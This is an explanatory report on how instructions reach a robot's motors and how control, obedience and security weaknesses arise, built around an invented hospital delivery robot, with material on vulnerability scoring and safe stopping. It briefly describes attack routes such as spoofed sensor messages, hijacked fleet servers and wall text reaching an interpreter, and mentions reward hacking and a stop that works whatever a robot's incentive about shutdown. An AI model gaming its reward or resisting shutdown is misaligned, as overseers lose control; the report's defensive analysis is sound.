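# Security, control and obedience vulnerabilities of autonomous robots

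## How an instruction becomes a movement, and three ways it goes wrong

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements towards a goal. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and hospital delivery robots. Because they are physical machines with motors, a software fault or careless order can cause a collision or a fire. Harm happens mainly because the people responsible cannot stop or correct the robot in time, the robot carries out an instruction it should have refused, or someone without authority takes over its software, accounts or sensors.

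The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". Autonomy concerns how the robot carries out a task, and people still set the task. A robot that stands in a corridor waiting for a command is already in autonomous mode, an example given in the draft revision of the vocabulary, ISO (2025). People set tasks through instructions, which here means anything a person says, types or signals to make the robot do something or stop doing it.

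### An invented hospital robot and the people around it

Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot with parts much like those of real robots. It has wheels, a locked drawer, a microphone, cameras and a laser scanner. Nurses tell it aloud what to carry and where. It reports its position to a fleet server, the computer the hospital uses to monitor and direct all its robots. When it gets stuck, a remote operator can drive it over the network.

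The nearest real machine is probably Moxi, which Diligent Robotics has placed in more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* reports that nurses give Moxi its orders through a touchpad on its chest. The invented robot instead takes spoken orders through a microphone, which picks up everybody in the corridor.

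The operator is the person responsible for running the robot. In this hospital, that is a member of staff at the fleet server. ISO's 2021 vocabulary limits the operator's job to starting, monitoring and stopping the robot, while the 2025 draft adds changing its parameters and programs. A buyer should establish which definition a contract uses, because under the wider one the operator may also raise the robot's speed limit.

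The user is the person the robot serves, such as the nurse who sends the samples. Standards do not always separate the user from the operator. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), for example, counts the operator as a user too. The distinction matters later because the two have different powers over the robot.

A bystander is anyone else within the robot's reach, such as a visitor, a cleaner or a patient asleep by the door. European machinery law has a broader term, "exposed person", which the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) define as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. This includes the nurse loading the drawer. A person's role can also change during a shift. A nurse who orders a delivery is a user, but becomes a bystander when squeezing past another ward's robot ten minutes later.

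A safe state is the condition a robot should fall back to when something fails. ISO's 2014 standard describes it as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". For the hospital robot, that usually means standing still with the brakes on, but not if it is blocking a fire exit.

### From the spoken order to the motors

A nurse tells a robot, "Take these samples to the laboratory." The microphone turns the sound into a signal, and speech-recognition software turns the signal into text. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes one implementation, a robot arm whose software transcribes speech continuously but passes a command on only when the sentence ends with the word "execute". The word "STOP" halts the arm until someone says "OKAY". When three people each spoke 30 commands, the system's mean accuracy was about 98%,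 with occasional errors in the longer, multi-step commands.

The result is imprecise because there were only three speakers (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 100%), and speech is harder to recognize in a hospital corridor than in most places. Two features of the design matter more than the score. A code word shows that the speaker has finished but doesn't identify the speaker. The spoken "STOP" also depends on the same microphone and recognition software as the orders, so a fault in either can let a movement begin and then block the command to stop it.

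The text then goes to an interpreter, which turns ordinary language into a task the rest of the software can use. Typed orders from an app or web page can enter at this step. In *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025), a person types a request into a browser, and a large language model (an AI model trained on text) converts it into a plan in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. The plan gives the waypoints, the intermediate positions the four-legged robot should walk through.

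This step discards the nurse's voice, uniform and reason for the order, and the plan keeps only a destination and an action. Unless the interpreter adds a field for the speaker, no later step can distinguish a nurse's order from a visitor's.

The planner then works out how to reach the destination. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual division of labour: perception software turns raw sensor readings into a picture of obstacles and free space, planning software turns that picture and a map into waypoints, and control software turns the waypoints into motor commands. Many robots split planning further, between a global planner that chooses the whole route and a local planner that handles new obstacles, such as a trolley someone has just left in the way.

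*FollowUpBot* (2025) applies this arrangement on a hospital ward. The robot builds a map that marks beds, walls and restricted zones, then plans a route using penalties for the distance and risk of each stretch. A separate local controller follows the route and steers around moving obstacles. For the invented robot, a designer has to decide whether to close an isolation ward completely or just give it a high penalty. A planner that only compares penalties will send the robot through the ward whenever every other route has a higher total.

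Middleware carries the messages between these parts. The most familiar example is ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which one program publishes messages under a named topic and other programs read them. The four-legged robot's plan reaches its motion planner this way. On the robot arm, the speech software also runs as a ROS component, so middleware connects all the software parts, not just the planner to the next stage. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots and found that about a third dealt with ROS and the related messaging system DDS. Researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can insert commands into such a system when its owner leaves it unprotected.

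The motor controller comes last. It compares where the robot is with where it should be, and keeps adjusting the motors' power to shrink the difference. By now the order has become a speed and a direction, which look the same whether the robot is carrying samples to the laboratory or rolling towards a patient who must not have visitors.

### Side channels

The robot's sensors, like the nurse's voice, can make it move. Neupane and colleagues point out that tampering with a camera or laser scanner corrupts the data that object recognition and then navigation depend on, so a person can change the robot's route without giving it an order. If the interpreter also handles text from the cameras, a notice on a wall may reach it in much the same form as a spoken request.

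The fleet server and the cloud accounts behind it can send tasks to every robot at once, which makes them a security risk. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a hospital fleet server that an outsider could use to take control of the robots until the maker fixed it in Version 24.

A software update can change more than any single order can, because it can replace the interpreter, the planner and the limits on both. Such updates are routine. Diligent Robotics uses data from working Moxi robots to train their AI models in the cloud. According to AWS, which supplies the cloud service, the refined models then go back into the robots.

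Instructions can also come from a remote operator. Aethon, which makes the TUG delivery robot, has described a command centre that supports more than 450 robots around the clock and resolves over 97% of their alerts without involving the customer on site. Even if the manufacturer's figure is too high, it means that people outside the building routinely deal with robots inside it. A nurse who sees a stuck robot start moving again may not know who or what restarted it.

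These channels can conflict. ISO's 2025 draft describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person's steering can override the robot's program, or the program can override the person, for instance to avoid a collision. The draft also defines a "single point of control", which means that only one source can start the robot moving and no other source can override it. The hospital robot as described falls well short of that, because a voice, an app, the fleet server and a remote driver can each set it in motion.

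Running everything on board does not remove the problem either. All of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on the robot, so it can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi, and it has a mobile connection as a fallback. This is sensible, since a robot that stopped in every dead spot would be useless and sometimes in the way. But if the only stop button within reach sends its signal over the network, losing the connection disables the button while the robot keeps moving.

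### One outcome, three causes

Suppose the hospital robot drives into an isolation ward where a patient has a dangerous infection. The logs and the damage may look much the same in each of the following cases.

In one case, a nurse has properly sent the robot to ward 6, but staff turn the ward into an isolation ward while the robot is on its way. The operator sees the problem and presses "stop" in the app, but the signal takes four seconds to pass through the fleet server. At one metre per second, the robot travels four metres before it begins to brake, and by then it is through the door. This is a control vulnerability, a weakness that keeps the responsible people from stopping, correcting or taking over the robot in time.

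In another hospital, a visitor who wants to send flowers to a relative tells a robot, "Take this to ward 6," and it does. Every component works as its maker intended, but the hospital has an obedience vulnerability, a weakness in how the robot treats instructions. A robot with this weakness may obey a harmful instruction, obey the wrong person, or refuse a proper instruction, such as a nurse then telling it to leave the ward.

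An intruder could also log in to the fleet server with a stolen password and send the robot to ward 6. This would exploit a security vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets someone without permission read, change or command the robot.

Neither the visitor nor the outsider who used the server account had permission to give the order. To tell the obedience case from the security case, an investigator can trace the order back to where it entered the system and ask whether the person who gave it was allowed to use that entry point. Anyone could speak into the microphone, so the fault lay in what the robot did with the visitor's words. The server account was supposed to be closed to outsiders, and the fault was in how it was protected. If the visitor had instead picked up a nurse's unlocked phone and typed the same request into the app, that would also be a security case. If the order was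 proper when the nurse gave it but the correction didn't arrive in time, the fault lay in control.

The test applies to each weakness, and one incident can expose several. If an intruder sends the robot to ward 6 and the operator's stop command also arrives late, the hospital has two weaknesses to repair.

### Why one remedy leaves the others open

Encryption scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and with suitable checks it also reveals tampering. It would help against an intruder on the hospital's network, but neither encryption nor a password can stop a bad order from the rightful user. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who build robots that can decline orders, give an example in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017). A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil over the salad, without noticing that the robot is still in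 the kitchen. The robot pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire.

An intruder who can write directly to the motor controller can bypass a robot's ability to refuse bad orders. The checks that lead to a refusal happen earlier, at the interpreter or the planner, where the order still has some meaning to check. The 2015 Jeep Cherokee hack followed the same pattern. Neupane and colleagues recount that the attackers got in through a chip that could pass instructions to the steering and brakes.

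A fast, reliable stop is the closest thing to a general remedy, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. But a person or a monitoring system must first notice that something is wrong. Nobody may be watching when the robot sets off with the visitor's flowers at three in the morning, and an intruder who controls the fleet server may be able to block any stop signal that passes through it.

Fixing one vulnerability can also worsen another. Requiring a login before the stop button works keeps pranksters from halting deliveries, but it delays the operator by seconds when a child runs into the corridor. A fix for an obedience vulnerability can likewise create a control vulnerability, because a robot that checks a "stop" command as strictly as a delivery order may refuse a legitimate one.

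Surve and colleagues found a similar unevenness in the research. They report that sensor attacks often have tested countermeasures, while the parts of the robot that deal with people have few, and that only a few studies follow an attack from one part of the robot into another. They recommend connected defences, with authenticated messages behind every human command, sensor checks before planning, and hard limits at the level of motor control. This advice is good but incomplete, because they searched for studies of attacks, and the owner with the olive oil was not attacking anyone. Briggs and Scheutz see the main problem as people who make mistakes, fail to pay attention or set out to deceive the robot. A hospital that works only from a list of attacks will miss the risks from mistakes and inattention.

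Safety standards are also catching up unevenly. ISO's 2014 standard for personal care robots already had clauses on stopping and on incorrect autonomous decisions. The draft of its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds cyber security. The draft's table of contents has separate headings for stopping, autonomous decisions, unauthorised use and cyber security, but none for harmful orders given by an authorised person.

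## List the robot's weaknesses and rank them

An assessor can start by drawing the command path, the chain of parts through which an instruction passes on its way to the motors. For the hospital robot, the main path runs from the microphone through the interpreter, planner and middleware to the motor controller. The drawing also needs arrows for the sensors, fleet server, update service, remote driver and stop button. The accounts behind these are easy to forget because nothing on the robot shows that they exist, but attackers are likely to target these credentials, cloud services and update channels, according to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026).

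Every arrow stands for a message. For each one, the assessor asks what the robot would do if the message were false, late, missing or from the wrong sender. For example, a false message from the laser scanner to the planner could show an empty corridor where a patient is standing, and a late one shows where the patient was a second ago. If no message comes, the robot ought to stop, but a badly written planner may keep moving the robot based on the last scan it received. The assessor checks the sender because another program on an unprotected network can publish readings in the scanner's name.

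The answers should describe movements and injuries, such as "hits a patient at walking speed", so that an assessor can rank them. "Loss of data integrity" is too vague to rank because it could mean a wrong clock setting or a fault that breaks a patient's hip.

The rank then depends on how badly the movement could hurt someone, how easily the cause could arise, and how likely it is that a person or safety device will correct the robot in time. There is much less time to do this than in office computing. Surve and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot's movement control often runs in cycles of under 10 milliseconds, so a detector that needs seconds can only help to explain the accident afterwards. One defence in their catalogue, tested on a service robot called TIAGo, takes about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react to an unauthorised command. At one metre per second, the hospital robot would travel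 about a metre before it began to brake. The defence could still keep the robot out of a ward at the far end of the corridor, but it would react too late to protect a patient standing beside it.

### Accidents and adversaries

Safety engineers list a robot's weaknesses through hazard analysis, starting from an injury and working back to the faults and mistakes that could cause it. Security engineers use threat modelling, in which they imagine a person who wants to misuse the robot and work out what that person could reach. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte et al., 2018) likewise distinguishes safety, which deals with accidents and malfunctions, from security, which deals with malicious actors.

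The two methods treat probability differently. If a scanner and a brake each fail on one day in a thousand, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. A safety engineer may reasonably accept that. But an intruder who controls a computer on which both depend can disable them together, and can wait until the corridor is full. The security company VicOne similarly argued in The Robot Report that robot makers invest heavily in testing and simulation, but cyberattacks can still create conditions outside their test plans. VicOne sells protection against such attacks, but the example above supports its point.

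Threat modelling has the opposite gap, because it leaves out problems that involve no adversary, such as dust on the scanner or a distracted owner with olive oil. Even the catalogue of attacks by Surve and colleagues includes "reward hacking", where a robot trained to earn a high score finds a way to earn it without doing the job. Their example is a household robot that is rewarded for staying active near its charging dock and spins in place. A hospital would still want this design fault on its list, even though no attacker is involved.

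An assessor can combine the two analyses in one graph. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does this by linking software flaws to physical hazards, so that a reader can trace a route from a flaw to an injury. It scores each part by how many others lie downstream of it. According to the paper, this score can mislead, because a part with a single link to a severe hazard may score lower than one with links to several minor hazards. In the hospital robot, counting links would put the motor controller near the bottom of the ranking, because it has only one important link, to the wheels.

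### A catalogue of attacks and a score

Nobody has to think of every attack from scratch. Surve and colleagues narrowed 530 papers down to the 89 studies in their review, and drew from them 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sort these into seven layers:

- physical: motors, power and structure
- sensing and perception
- data processing: the fast calculations behind each movement
- middleware
- decision-making
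- application: task scripts, apps and updates
- social interface: the speech, gestures and images through which people deal with the robot

The model was designed for humanoid robots, but most of it also applies to a robot on wheels. An assessor can compare the hospital robot's command path with the model and look for missing arrows.

Defences are weakest at the social interface because of their quality rather than their number. The catalogue lists five defences against five attacks for that layer, compared with seven against eleven for decision-making. But Surve and colleagues found few practical defences with good evidence behind them, and most of those deal with only one kind of attack. Two of the five, for instance, block commands hidden in ultrasound or light but not commands that a visitor speaks in an ordinary voice.

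RISK-MAP, a scoring method from the same researchers, gives a robot a percentage score. For each attack that applies to the robot, it multiplies likelihood by impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1, to get a severity. A defence's coverage of an attack is how well it could block the attack multiplied by how fully the maker has put it in place. A strong defence (0.75) that is only half in place (0.5) therefore covers 0.375 of the attack. If a second defence covers 0.5, the two together leave a gap of 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.31, so they cover about 69%. The final score is the average coverage of all these attacks, weighted by severity.

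Suppose only two attacks apply to a robot. One has a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, giving a severity of 0.4, and the two defences above cover 69% of it. The other is less likely (0.2) but catastrophic (1.0), giving a severity of 0.2, and the robot has no defence against it. The score is 0.4 × 0.69 divided by 0.6, or 46%. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell that the catastrophic attack would succeed.

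Surve and colleagues scored three real robots. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, got 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's social robot Pepper 39.9%. They worked from public datasheets and documentation and did not attack the robots, so the scores reflect the defences that makers document. When they reran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the inputs at random by up to 25%, the totals moved by only about three or four points. This test doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because random errors in hundreds of inputs largely cancel out, whereas datasheets that exaggerated every defence would shift the whole score. The method also assumes that defences work independently, which is doubtful when two of them run on the same computer.

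Surve and colleagues warn that a simpler robot can score higher just because it lacks a vulnerable part. They recommend using the method to find weak layers within one robot, rather than to rank very different robots. A robot with a high total score can also have a risky attack route between layers. Digit's total score is twice Pepper's, but for one chain of attack in Digit, from data processing through decision-making to applications, they estimated a remaining risk of 0.113. They estimated 0.078 for a comparable chain in Pepper.

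### What a count of published flaws shows

The list can also draw on flaws that researchers have already published. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched an open database covering robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, in which 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

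The figures for robots alone are more useful to a hospital. Of 255 robot records, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously threaten physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks. VicOne helped build the database and, according to The Robot Report, ran a hacking exercise at the group's DEF CON event. VicOne sells robot security and so has some interest in a high number, so a buyer should read the individual records before relying on the 31.8%.

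The number of flaws researchers publish depends heavily on where they look and how hard. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the security company's 2017 survey found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, or fewer than four per robot. In 2026, researchers with an AI tool found 38 flaws of the same kinds in just three consumer robots, or about 13 per robot. The robots were different and AI had made the search much easier, so the higher rate doesn't show that robots had become three times worse.

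Price also affects which robots researchers test. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A hospital robot with no published flaws may be well built, or it may cost too much for researchers to buy and take apart. Some makers also discourage reports. When researchers contacted Hypershell, which makes one of the three consumer robots, the company replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

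Counting records is also a poor way to measure risk. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) describes a default login in mobile robots from the company MiR that lets an attacker take control remotely. Researchers confirmed it in two models, and the maker said it might apply to three more. It counts as one record no matter how many of these robots a hospital owns. A published flaw doesn't mean that anyone has used it in an attack, and when Surve and colleagues wrote their review in 2025, they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot. A hospital therefore can't use the database to estimate how likely an attack is, but it can use it to find which flaws to ask the maker about, for the exact model and software version it plans to buy.

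### Why a severity score can miss an injury

Many published flaws come with a score out of 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that the score combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether information leaks, changes or becomes unavailable).

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues use version 3 to score an example flaw that lets outsiders control robots made by Robotis over a network. The flaw gets 3.9 points for ease of exploitation and 5.2 for impact, for a total of 9.1, which counts as critical. The calculation leaves out the robot's weight, speed and reach, so a driverless forklift with the same flaw would also get 9.1.

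Their other example is a plug-in device for cars with a weak default password, through which an attacker could make the car crash. The flaw scores 7.6, or 8.8 if the assessor counts effects beyond the device itself. Although it could kill people, it ranks below the flaw in the Robotis robots. CVSS was never meant to measure physical harm, so the mistake lies less in CVSS than in using its scores for that purpose.

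CVSS also gives little weight to attacks that require physical access, with a multiplier of 0.2 compared with 0.85 for network attacks. If an intruder had to plug a cable into the Robotis robot, its score would fall from 9.1 to 6.1, or "medium", although the intruder would gain the same control. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues trace the low weight to servers being kept in restricted, monitored rooms, and object that anyone can walk up to a robot in a public place. The car industry has the same problem. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) finds that two of the example methods in the car-security standard ISO/SAE 21434 rate any attack needing physical access as "very low" in feasibility, whatever is at stake.

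The newer CVSS 4.0 partly fixes this. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, said in SecurityWeek that it had added safety values to the supplemental and environmental groups of measures. According to Rapid7 (2023), the supplemental value rates predictable injury and is optional. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) notes that this value does not directly change the base score, the number most people see. A buyer should therefore ask for the environmental score, which an owner works out for a particular site, and check that it includes a safety value.

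Mayoral Vilches and colleagues at the security companies Alias Robotics and IOActive proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System in 2018. It keeps the structure of CVSS but also considers harm to people and surroundings, the age of the flaw, and effects on other parts of the system, and it distinguishes more finely between kinds of access. The safety rating must be judged separately for each robot, so a buyer cannot copy it from a database.

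CISA uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. One of its tables, reproduced in *Conflicting Scores*, contains a good rule for robots: irreversible harm to public well-being always leads to a "high" rating, even if the organisation's own work hardly suffers.

### Six weaknesses of the hospital robot

The table below also puts harm first. Each column runs from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst. For harm, 3 means death or lasting injury, 2 means an injury or illness that needs treatment, and 1 means damage or delay. For access, 3 means anyone in the corridor could cause the problem or it could happen by accident, 2 means causing it requires a stolen login or a few minutes alone with the robot, and 1 means it requires access to the manufacturer's own systems. For correction, 3 means nobody is likely to step in before the harm occurs, 2 means a person or device might, and 1 means one almost certainly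 will. The assessor sorts the weaknesses by harm, then sorts those with equal harm scores by access multiplied by correction.

| Rank | Link | What could go wrong | Harm | Access | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop button in the app to robot | The signal gets lost in a Wi-Fi dead spot, and the robot hits a patient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2= | Laser scanner to planner | A false reading hides a patient, though the cameras may still see them | 3 | 3 | 2 |
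| 2= | Fleet server to robots | An intruder sends every robot a false task and blocks the stop signal | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Service socket to motor controller | Someone plugs in a laptop and raises the speed limit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Update service to robot | A forged update removes the limits on movement | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Microphone to interpreter | A visitor sends the robot into an isolation ward | 2 | 3 | 2 |

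The assessor leaves harm out of the multiplication because a nuisance that anyone can cause and nobody can prevent (1 × 3 × 3) would otherwise rank equally with the forged update (3 × 1 × 3), which could kill someone.

The scores are still judgements, and changing one can change the ranking. An engineer might give the microphone a 1 or 2 for harm because the robot hits nobody. An infection-control nurse might give it a 3 because the robot will leave the isolation ward again and carry the infection to other patients. The microphone would then move from last place to joint second. The assessor should fill in the table with people who know the wards, and ask them to score each row independently before they compare answers.

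Five of the six rows have a 3 for harm, because almost any heavy moving machine could in theory kill a frail patient, so that column barely affects the ranking. A hospital with a longer list would need a finer scale, perhaps one that also counts how many people a failure could affect. That would put the fleet server above the scanner.

The table also shows roughly how much a remedy would help. If the hospital fitted a stop button on the robot itself, wired to cut power to the motors, and staff were always close enough to press it, the correction score in the first row would fall from 3 to 1. The lost stop signal would then drop from first place to joint fourth with the forged update.

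## Make sure the robot can be stopped and its movements limited

A stop button on the hospital robot is an emergency stop, which a person presses on seeing danger. A protective stop happens automatically when a device such as a laser scanner detects someone in the robot's way. Designers should rely mainly on the protective stop, because an emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger in time, is close enough to reach the button and has a hand free. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a Doosan Robotics manual for its robot arms, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and "not a safeguard".

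ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also sets a stricter requirement for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. The 2025 edition requires both stops, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety. By default, the protective stop must reach safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and the emergency stop only SIL 1. Each higher level allows roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures per hour.

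These rules were written for factories, though a hospital can borrow them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and lists healthcare robots and service robots for the public among the exclusions.

### Three ways to stop

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains the three categories that the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines:

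- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

Category 0 needs the least equipment to work, but the stop is uncontrolled. The same company's *Glossary* warns that an arm can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. An arm passing over a bed could swing into the patient. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path if the controller still works. Category 2 allows a quick restart, but a software fault could also restart the robot while someone is leaning over it. According to a reposted engineering article, also called *Stop Categories*, the main international and US standards therefore allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, while a Canadian standard also accepts category 2.

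For the hospital robot, category 1 is a sensible choice, with a timer that cuts the power anyway if controlled braking takes too long.

### What counts as safe depends on the job

The delivery robot is an easy case. If springs clamp its brakes shut whenever the current fails, a flat battery stops it as safely as the stop button does, without relying on software. For other robots, the designer has to ask what would happen if the power failed during each stage of the job.

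A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground at about 70 km/h. Hovering is safer, but only while the battery lasts and the drone can hold its position. A reasonable sequence is to hover briefly, then land at a spot the operator chose beforehand. If the drone is on the ground and somebody's fingers are near a propeller, it is right to cut the power immediately.

A robot that lifts patients out of bed must not drop them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires an industrial arm to hold a safe position when the power fails. A lifting robot needs at least this safeguard. But a patient who goes into cardiac arrest in the robot's arms can't stay there until an engineer arrives, so staff need a way to lower the patient by hand, without power. An arm that freezes while pressing on someone's chest will keep pressing, so staff also need to be able to open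 the grip.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot has no passive safe state while walking, because cutting its power makes it fall. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how far ordinary safety equipment can help. Their Unitree G1 robot carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with one open side, guarded by a light curtain that detects anyone who breaks its beams. The curtain and an emergency button fed a safety controller, which sent stop orders wirelessly to the robot. The robot then had to come to a balanced stand with its motors still running.

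Established methods can assess everything up to the point where the stop order leaves the safety controller. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, two switches then cut the power, and the whole chain fails dangerously about seven times per billion hours. The G1 relies on balancing software instead of those switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

The team broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These results are encouraging, but twelve successes are too few to rule out that the robot falls in one stop out of five. Stopping too abruptly can also topple it. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first, so the safety distance must allow for the moment in the stride when stopping takes longest.

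Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to predict whether a G1 could still stop safely from its current position and movement. They recorded the robot at work, replayed the recordings in simulation, triggered a stop at many moments and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. On five new recordings of the real robot, the monitor flagged 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail, but also 30% of the moments when a stop would be safe.

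In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments but also rejected 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, which seems too generous. The real recordings gave a lower rate. In another simulated test, the monitor's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip, because a robot whose feet can't slip trips when it stops hard. Five months later, the Siemens study, which involved three of the same researchers, concluded that a learned monitor of this kind does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

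Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to a category 1 stop, but leave open whether and when the power goes off. If it stays on, the stop looks more like category 2, which most standards reject for emergencies. For now, they recommend limiting walking speed and using physical protection against falls.

### What the standards have settled by 2026

Standards bodies agree that robot standards have gaps, but not yet on how to fill them. An IEEE (2025) report found that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for a new ISO standard. The proposal notes that ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around.

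Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover an ordinary hospital ward even after publication.

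China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. A low speed limit makes a collision less harmful, but it doesn't specify how the robot should stop without falling. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry has also put forward plans for mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. The ministry opened these plans for comment only in December 2026.

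### How much room the robot needs

A robot near people has to start braking while there is still enough room to stop. ISO's formula for that distance first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it out term by term. In words:

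**Required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins**

The reaction time runs from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes start to work, and the stopping time from then until the robot stops. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds.

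Suppose the hospital robot and a person are moving towards each other. The robot travels at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the walking speed to assume when no sensor measures it. At that speed, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. It therefore needs a separation of at least 1.1 metres, before margins, to stop in time.

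If the stop signal travels over the hospital network and arrives half a second late, the reaction time becomes 0.6 seconds. The person covers 1.6 metres, and the robot travels 0.6 metres before braking. With the braking distance, the total is 2.4 metres. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres because both keep moving. The four-second delay through the fleet server in the earlier example would require 11.5 metres, far more than the robot would have if a visitor stepped out of a doorway.

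The stop should not depend on the network. The scanner and the stop button should connect directly to a small safety controller on the robot, which can brake the wheels itself. This connection should also bypass the planner, which may have crashed or be causing the dangerous movement. A stop that bypasses the planner works whether or not the robot has an incentive to accept being switched off. A balancing robot needs its balance controller to stop safely, but its stop can still bypass the planner that chooses its tasks.

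A buyer should check the figures that go into the formula. In an example, the proximity survey calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a commercial arm moving at 5 m/s, leaving out some of the margins. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, but steady braking from that speed in that time takes 25 centimetres. The result should be closer to 0.44 metres. Zhang and colleagues assume that people approach at only 0.8 m/s, because their workspace is small. In the hospital example, that assumption would cut the distance from 1.1 to 0.7 metres, which would be too short for a nurse in a hurry.

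The right figures can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the required distance grows from about 1.9 to 2.86 metres because the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, brakes less strongly and measures positions less accurately. The weaker braking alone adds 0.70 metres. The hospital should measure the stopping distance with the robot's drawer full and the floor freshly mopped, and repeat the test as the brakes wear.

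### A monitor between the planner and the motors

A motion monitor compares each movement command with set limits, then passes, corrects or blocks it. Because the monitor doesn't need the reason for a movement, it stays simple enough to test thoroughly and can still catch a dangerous movement when the interpreter has misread an order.

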